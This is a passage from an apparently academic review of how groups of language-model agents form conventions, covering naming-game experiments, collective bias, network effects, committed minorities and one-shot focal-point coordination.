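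To describe this behaviour, Yao and colleagues give each agent a modified payoff, which is its own payoff plus a weight θ times its estimate of the others' payoffs, minus a penalty for acting differently from them. They inferred from the agents' written reasoning and choices how the weights change. In their account, θ falls as the last round approaches and drops sharply if another agent stops cooperating.

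Concern for others could help agents settle. In the ring of three agents with bonuses of 1 and matches worth 2, agent 1 leaves (a, a, b) because it gains 1, although agent 2 loses 2. If agent 1 puts weight θ on the others' payoffs, its weighted gain from leaving is 1 − 2θ, so it stays when θ is at least 1/2. The others have no reason to move either, so (a, a, b) becomes stable in a game that otherwise has no stable outcome.

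However, the three agents stuck at (JSON, JSON, XML) would stay there even if they fully shared one another's interests, as long as they considered only single moves. If one of the JSON agents switched alone, it would lose 0.5, the other JSON agent would lose 1, and the XML agent would gain 1, so the total would fall from 6 to 5.5.

### How the history reaches the agent

A language model sees only the history in its prompt, so whoever designs the prompt partly decides what kind of learner it is. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested this in a game where agents repeatedly choose routes through a road network and lose time when many choose the same road. They combined three choices about the history:

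- a full transcript of the conversation or a short summary;
- the agent's payoffs or its regret, here the gap between its payoff in a round and the best one available;
- only the agent's own actions or everyone's.

Agents played more steadily and closer to equilibrium when they received summaries and regrets. When they were told everyone's actions, more of them kept changing routes. These differences are notable because standard learning algorithms handle this kind of game easily, and human players approach its equilibrium with practice.

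Seeing others' actions may have this effect because agents all notice the same uncrowded road and move there together. Two agents using different formats make the same mistake when each switches to the other's format at the same time. But drivers want to avoid a crowd, while users of a format want to join one, so the best form of history to give agents in routing may not be the best for conventions. For example, an agent that sees only its own actions and payoffs may take longer to notice that everyone else has moved to XML.

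The history an agent sees also affects which theory is relevant. An agent that sees only its own actions and payoffs has the same information as Marden's payoff-based learners, and one that sees its regrets resembles his regret-based learners. The guarantees for those learners do not extend to language-model agents, because nobody has shown that a language model processes this information as the proofs require.

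### Agents that remember their own moves and choose at random

The non-convergence theorem for uncoordinated updating applies only to agents that choose deterministically, ignore their own choices and look back over a limited number of rounds. It does not cover decentralised Q-learners, because they keep a satisfactory baseline and revise at random. It also does not cover Kang's sampling agents, because their choices are random and their beliefs depend on the whole history.

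The theorem also does not cover a typical language-model agent if its prompt includes its own earlier choices or it samples its answers. Limiting the length of the prompt does not change this, because all the theorem's conditions must hold together. They would hold for an agent that always gives the same answer to the same prompt and sees only the others' last few choices. If such agents could settle on either of two conventions, some sequence of updates could keep them switching forever.

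Agents that the theorem doesn't cover may still fail to settle. An agent can remember its own moves and still swap formats every round. Random choices help only if they are random enough when the agents need to act differently. As with inertia, two mismatched agents that almost always switch at the same time can take a long time to match, so a model that picks the best reply with near certainty may coordinate more slowly than one whose choices are more random.

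## Experiments on conventions among language-model agents

The *naming game* is the standard experiment on whether a group can form a convention through repeated play. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each name an option without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if their choices match and lose points if they differ. The agents start with empty memories and can recall only their last few interactions.

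Best-responding agents would easily agree in this game, because no split between equally good names is stable when any agent can meet any other. Language models that even roughly best-respond should therefore agree too. The experiments are more informative about which name wins, how easily another can replace it, and what happens when agents meet only a few neighbours.

### Groups with preferences that single agents lack

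Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents. All agents in a group were copies of the same model, which was Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. Agents chose names from a set of ten single letters, which each prompt listed in a random order. They gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch, and each could see its last five interactions. Agents were not told in the prompt that they belonged to a group.

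Groups formed conventions whichever of the four models they ran. All but the Llama 2 groups did so within 15 *population rounds*, each of which has as many interactions as there are agents. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also formed conventions.

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, and the most common ones differed between models. The agents' first choices do not fully explain this. With empty memories, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters, but their groups still settled on some letters more often than others.

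Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M to find the source of this collective bias. Llama 3.1 initially chose M 50.8% of the time. It nearly always kept its letter after a match and switched to its partner's after a mismatch. By the third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time.

The third interaction shows where the preference for M comes from. In four of the eight most likely histories, the agent's partners have both used the same letter, and the agent picks that letter at least 98.9% of the time. In the other four it has seen each letter once, so a best-responder would be indifferent. The table shows how often the agent then copies the letter it saw last:

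| First two interactions | Saw Q last | Saw M last |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 45.1% | 84.8% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 84.1% | 93.6% |

An agent with no preference between the letters would have equal numbers in each row. Llama 3.1 therefore behaves much like a best-responder when its history favours one letter, and leans towards M when its history is evenly balanced. Other agents then see M more often, which gives them a reason to choose it too. These results are good evidence that the bias arises from how the model reads its memory, because the experimenters measured its response to each history directly.

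### Larger groups leave less to chance

Querying a model for every choice is too expensive in very large groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, instead extracted each model's *policy*, a table that gives the probability of each choice for every possible memory. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories. For each one, they read the score wᵢ that the model assigned to word i and made the probability of choosing that word proportional to

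e^(wᵢ/T),

where T is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. This has the same form as logit choice, with 1/T as the precision, but the scores are not payoffs. The theorem linking logit choice to the potential therefore does not apply. Simulations with these tables closely matched experiments that queried the models themselves.

Flint and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 on eleven word pairs, such as "her" and "his", from a benchmark of social stereotypes. They found that interaction could strengthen, create or reverse an individual preference. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", for example, but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay".

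Outcomes were more predictable in larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 62.6% of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, then in 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the groups grew. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so even a slight bias in the agents' policy leads every run to the same word. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

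This experiment tests the roles of chance and bias because the policies stayed the same while the group size changed. The result resembles stochastic stability in that one of several conventions prevails, but the experiment enlarges the group while keeping the noise fixed, instead of making errors rarer.

Flint and colleagues also wrote equations for an infinitely large group. In many cases the losing word was unstable, because once a few agents deviated from it, the policy led others to follow. Best-responding agents would have kept either word. For two of Llama's word pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more", large groups never agreed on one word and kept using both.

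### What sparse networks change

In these experiments any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put the same four policies on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They compared four kinds of network:

- a fully connected one, where anyone can meet anyone;
- a random one in which every agent has exactly four neighbours;
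- one with a few highly connected hubs and 8.6 neighbours per agent on average;
- one with little variation and 4.8 neighbours per agent on average.

The averages are for 10,000 agents. Each condition had 1,000 runs, except those with 100,000 agents, which had 300. Runs lasted at most 100,000 population rounds.

Of the 44 combinations of four models and eleven word pairs, 42 reached consensus in every run on every network. Human groups did less well in experiments that Passaro and colleagues cite, forming a group-wide convention when anyone could meet anyone but not on random networks where each person had four neighbours.

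Sparse networks usually slowed agreement. With four neighbours per agent, QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as in the fully connected network, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours, it took at most 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi-4 followed the same pattern, but Llama did not, and for three word pairs it agreed faster in sparser networks.

Hubs agreed somewhat sooner than other agents, mainly because they interacted more. Typically, the least-connected agents needed about 1.5 times as many rounds as the hubs to reach a given success rate. By the time the hubs reached it, they had taken part in about eight times as many interactions.

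For two word pairs tested with GPT-4o, the network also changed which word became the convention. Agents settled on "she" over "he" in 95% of fully connected runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with more. On the network with four neighbours each, they settled on "he" in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with 100,000. The change of network likewise replaced "tall" with "short". The reversal became more reliable as the groups grew, so chance cannot explain it. A likely reason is that agents who keep meeting the same neighbours build up different histories, and their policies respond to histories in a biased way.

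The two exceptions to consensus were the Llama word pairs that had already failed in well-mixed groups. Both sparse networks without large hubs restored agreement on "young" or "old" in every run. When each agent had four neighbours, agreement took a median of 64 to 79 rounds. For "more" and "less", the same network produced agreement in 10% of runs with 1,000 agents and in no runs with larger groups.

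Passaro and colleagues tested the explanation by reshuffling the links between agents before every interaction, so that each agent kept the same number of neighbours but no longer met the same ones repeatedly. The agents then never reached consensus on either of the two pairs, though they still did on a pair that had always converged. Consensus on those two pairs therefore depended on agents having lasting neighbours, and having few neighbours was not enough.

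Keeping the same neighbours can also slow consensus. On the network with hubs, reshuffling shortened the time to consensus by 14% in the median case and by 45% in the ten slowest cases. Without reshuffling, agents that had agreed locally apparently held out against the rest of the group, as cohesive groups do, but only temporarily.

This reshuffling control is the most direct test of a network mechanism in these experiments. But the simulations assume that a model would respond to a given history the same way on every network, and they rely on models from 2024 and early 2025.

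### When neighbours agree but the group does not

Small networks of agents can stay divided. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash, another older model, on each of eight networks in which every agent had three neighbours. Four networks were decentralised, with short paths and little clustering. The other four, which they call centralised, had longer paths and often tight local clusters. The agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Each of the 432 runs had 1,600 interactions.

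| | Final match rate, memory 2 | Final match rate, memory 10 | Interactions to settle, memory 2 | Interactions to settle, memory 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decentralised** | 99.6% | 85.2% | 419 | 615 |
| **Centralised** | 94.2% | 89.1% | 926 | 190 |

"Settling" here means that the number of letters in use stops changing much, even if several remain. Agents with long memories on centralised networks settled fastest, but they ended up divided among different letters. More letters remained in use on centralised networks at every memory length, and longer memories left more letters in use on both kinds of network.

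Cohesive groups may explain why divisions can last. Each agent in a closed ring has at least two of its three neighbours in the ring, so agents in two separate rings can keep different letters indefinitely. Networks of this size with three neighbours per agent always contain such rings.

Yet agents with short memories on decentralised networks almost always ended up matching, probably because small samples of recent play broke up the splits. Suppose two of an agent's neighbours use its letter and the third uses another. If the agent remembers two interactions, there is a 56% chance that it has seen the other letter at least as often as its own. If it remembers ten, the chance is only 21%. A short memory therefore adds noise that can break up a split, much as partial sampling does in adaptive play. The experiment tested the effects of memory and network shape directly, but it did not measure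 cohesion or isolate this source of noise.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also found that fictitious play over the remembered interactions predicted the agents' choices better than a learning rule that favours whichever choice has earned the agent most. This suggests that the agents were responding to what their partners did, although the sampling agents in Kang's theorem might produce similar choices. When the researchers showed 240 of the histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, each chose the same letter as Gemini about 95% of the time.

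In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two agents play a related game using a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. One agent sent short strings of meaningless symbols to the other, which used them to pick out one of four objects. To succeed, the two had to establish a code. They played 200 rounds, and both always saw the 20 most recent.

With 27 possible messages, agents who had only this history chose correctly in 66% of the last 50 rounds, compared with 25% by chance. A public table of successful messages raised this to 83%. A private list of code entries lowered it to 53%, because outdated and conflicting entries accumulated. In a separate test with 25 possible messages, agents who rewrote a private notebook after every round reached 87%. These differences show that both the form and the length of an agent's memory matter, though each comparison used only a few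 runs.

### Committed minorities

Researchers also test whether an established convention survives when they add *committed agents*, which always use a rival option. The *critical mass* is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the rest of the group switch to that option.

In Ashery and colleagues' groups, the critical mass of committed agents ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2, and it depended on which letter was in use. It took more committed agents to replace the letter a group tended to choose than to replace the other one. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

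Fully informed best-responders would switch only if more than half the population used the rival option. Agents with short memories are easier to move, even if they have no bias. Suppose each ordinary agent follows the majority of its last five partners. If a share y of the whole population uses the rival option, an agent sees it at least three times out of five with probability

f(y) = 10y³ − 15y⁴ + 6y⁵.

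If a share p of agents is committed to a new convention, the total share using it, y, is steady when y = p + (1 − p)f(y). Once p exceeds about 16.5%, the only solution is y = 1, so in a large, well-mixed population everyone switches.

Passaro and colleagues measured the critical mass for 10,000 agents that all began with the same word, with the committed agents placed at random. The table gives medians across word pairs. The "stronger" word is the one that usually won in the fully connected network.

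| | Replace stronger word, fully connected | Replace stronger word, four neighbours | Replace weaker word, fully connected | Replace weaker word, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1** | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| **QwQ-32B** | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| **Phi-4** | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

Many of these figures are far from 16.5%, so short memories alone cannot explain them. In a group of 10,000, about 20 committed agents are enough to overturn a convention on one of Llama's weaker words, which must be largely due to bias. The medians leave out 15 cases in which a Llama group abandoned its convention without any committed agents.

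The critical mass also depends on the committed agents' positions. On the network with hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest neighbours. This order held for every model and word pair, so it is a much more reliable result than the effect of sparse links, which lowered the critical mass for most models but raised it for Llama's stronger words.

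These experiments show how well a convention resists constant pressure. They do not test stochastic stability, because committed agents never return to the convention. With more than two options, indirect routes from one convention to another may also change the number of committed agents needed, and Passaro and colleagues cite *Indirect tipping* (2026) for this possibility.

### Agreement from the first move

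Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli co-wrote all three naming-game studies described so far that used 24 or more agents, and Passaro and colleagues reused the policies that Flint and colleagues had extracted, so an independent test is valuable. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the game with twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Groups of 24 agents chose from ten names and remembered five interactions, as in the original experiment.

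Ten of the twelve models formed conventions, but six did so suspiciously fast, meeting the test for a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which it could detect one. Bin Tareaf had kept the full record for five of these six, and in all five the agents matched on the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 interactions. All the agents had seen the names in the same order, so they could agree without learning anything from one another.

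Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own ordering of the names. The five models still converged, but they took 75 to 129 interactions. Qwen2.5-7B converged in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. Most groups therefore negotiated to some extent without the shared list, but a common preference for particular names still helped them. This control tests for a shared bias that could be mistaken for convergence through play. Ashery and colleagues had already randomised the order of their letters, so list position cannot explain their results.

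Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued in 2025 that the models in the original experiment may have been reproducing a known result, because their training data may have included descriptions of naming games. Ashery and colleagues published a reply. Bin Tareaf rewarded agents for mismatching, which should discourage conventions if agents respond to payoffs, and reports that conventions still formed. At least some of the agreement in these small models probably does not come from best response.

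Small changes to the prompt also affected whether agents formed a convention. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when the prompt presented the agent's persona as a sentence, but in none when it presented the persona as a table. Llama 3.1 8B never formed a convention until Bin Tareaf gave it a self-interested persona, after which it formed one in every run.

The models did not match human behaviour under pressure from a committed minority. In the human experiment that Bin Tareaf used for comparison, the critical mass was between 21% and 25%. Bin Tareaf could estimate it for seven models. Two switched at 20%, and five needed 30% or more. The figures for the models are the smallest tested shares that worked, so the true thresholds may be somewhat lower.

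### Guessing a convention without a history

If agents meet only once, they have no past play to respond to. They can match only if the same option stands out to all of them, which game theorists call a *focal point*. One-shot experiments therefore test shared biases and provide little evidence about whether agents would settle on a convention through repeated play.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from human experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants had to choose the answer they thought others would choose. A mixed group of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. There, the models tended to pick central options, while people used a wider range of cues. When asked for the answer most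 culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or outperformed people.

More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. This rule may be sensible for a single agent, but it does not coordinate agents whose lists are in different orders.

Copies of one model have an advantage because they are likely to share biases. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told agents that they were playing against copies of themselves. In one battle-of-the-sexes game, two copies both chose option A and received payoffs of 3 and 2, while players randomising according to the mixed equilibrium would average 1.2 each.

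Two hosted models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly all the two-player games. Open models were less consistent, and several did very badly when the players had to choose different options, because copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice. In the coordination game between teams of two or three agents, the best open models scored only slightly above the benchmark when each agent had two actions, and below it when each had three. Because of the cost, Sinishaw and colleagues did not run the hosted models in teams.

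Different models can fail to coordinate even when a safe option is available. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which deducts 5 points but guarantees a total of 5. She can also signal without losing points by turning a light on or off, but she and Bob have not agreed what the light means.

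If Bob guesses after seeing the signal and reads it correctly with probability p, the pair can expect 20p − 10 points. Signaling is therefore better than removing the wall, which earns 5 points, only if p is above 3/4. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on to mean "cat" and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Each described its own reading as the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average.

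GPT-5.2 did worse here when told that its partner was a copy of itself. It removed the wall in only about 5% of trials, down from about 75%, and still could not settle on a meaning for the light. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues remedied this by adding an instruction to every agent's prompt to avoid relying on arbitrary conventions. The agents then consistently removed the wall. But in games where agents had time to establish a convention during play, the same instruction led them to keep choosing the safe option, and they never formed a convention.
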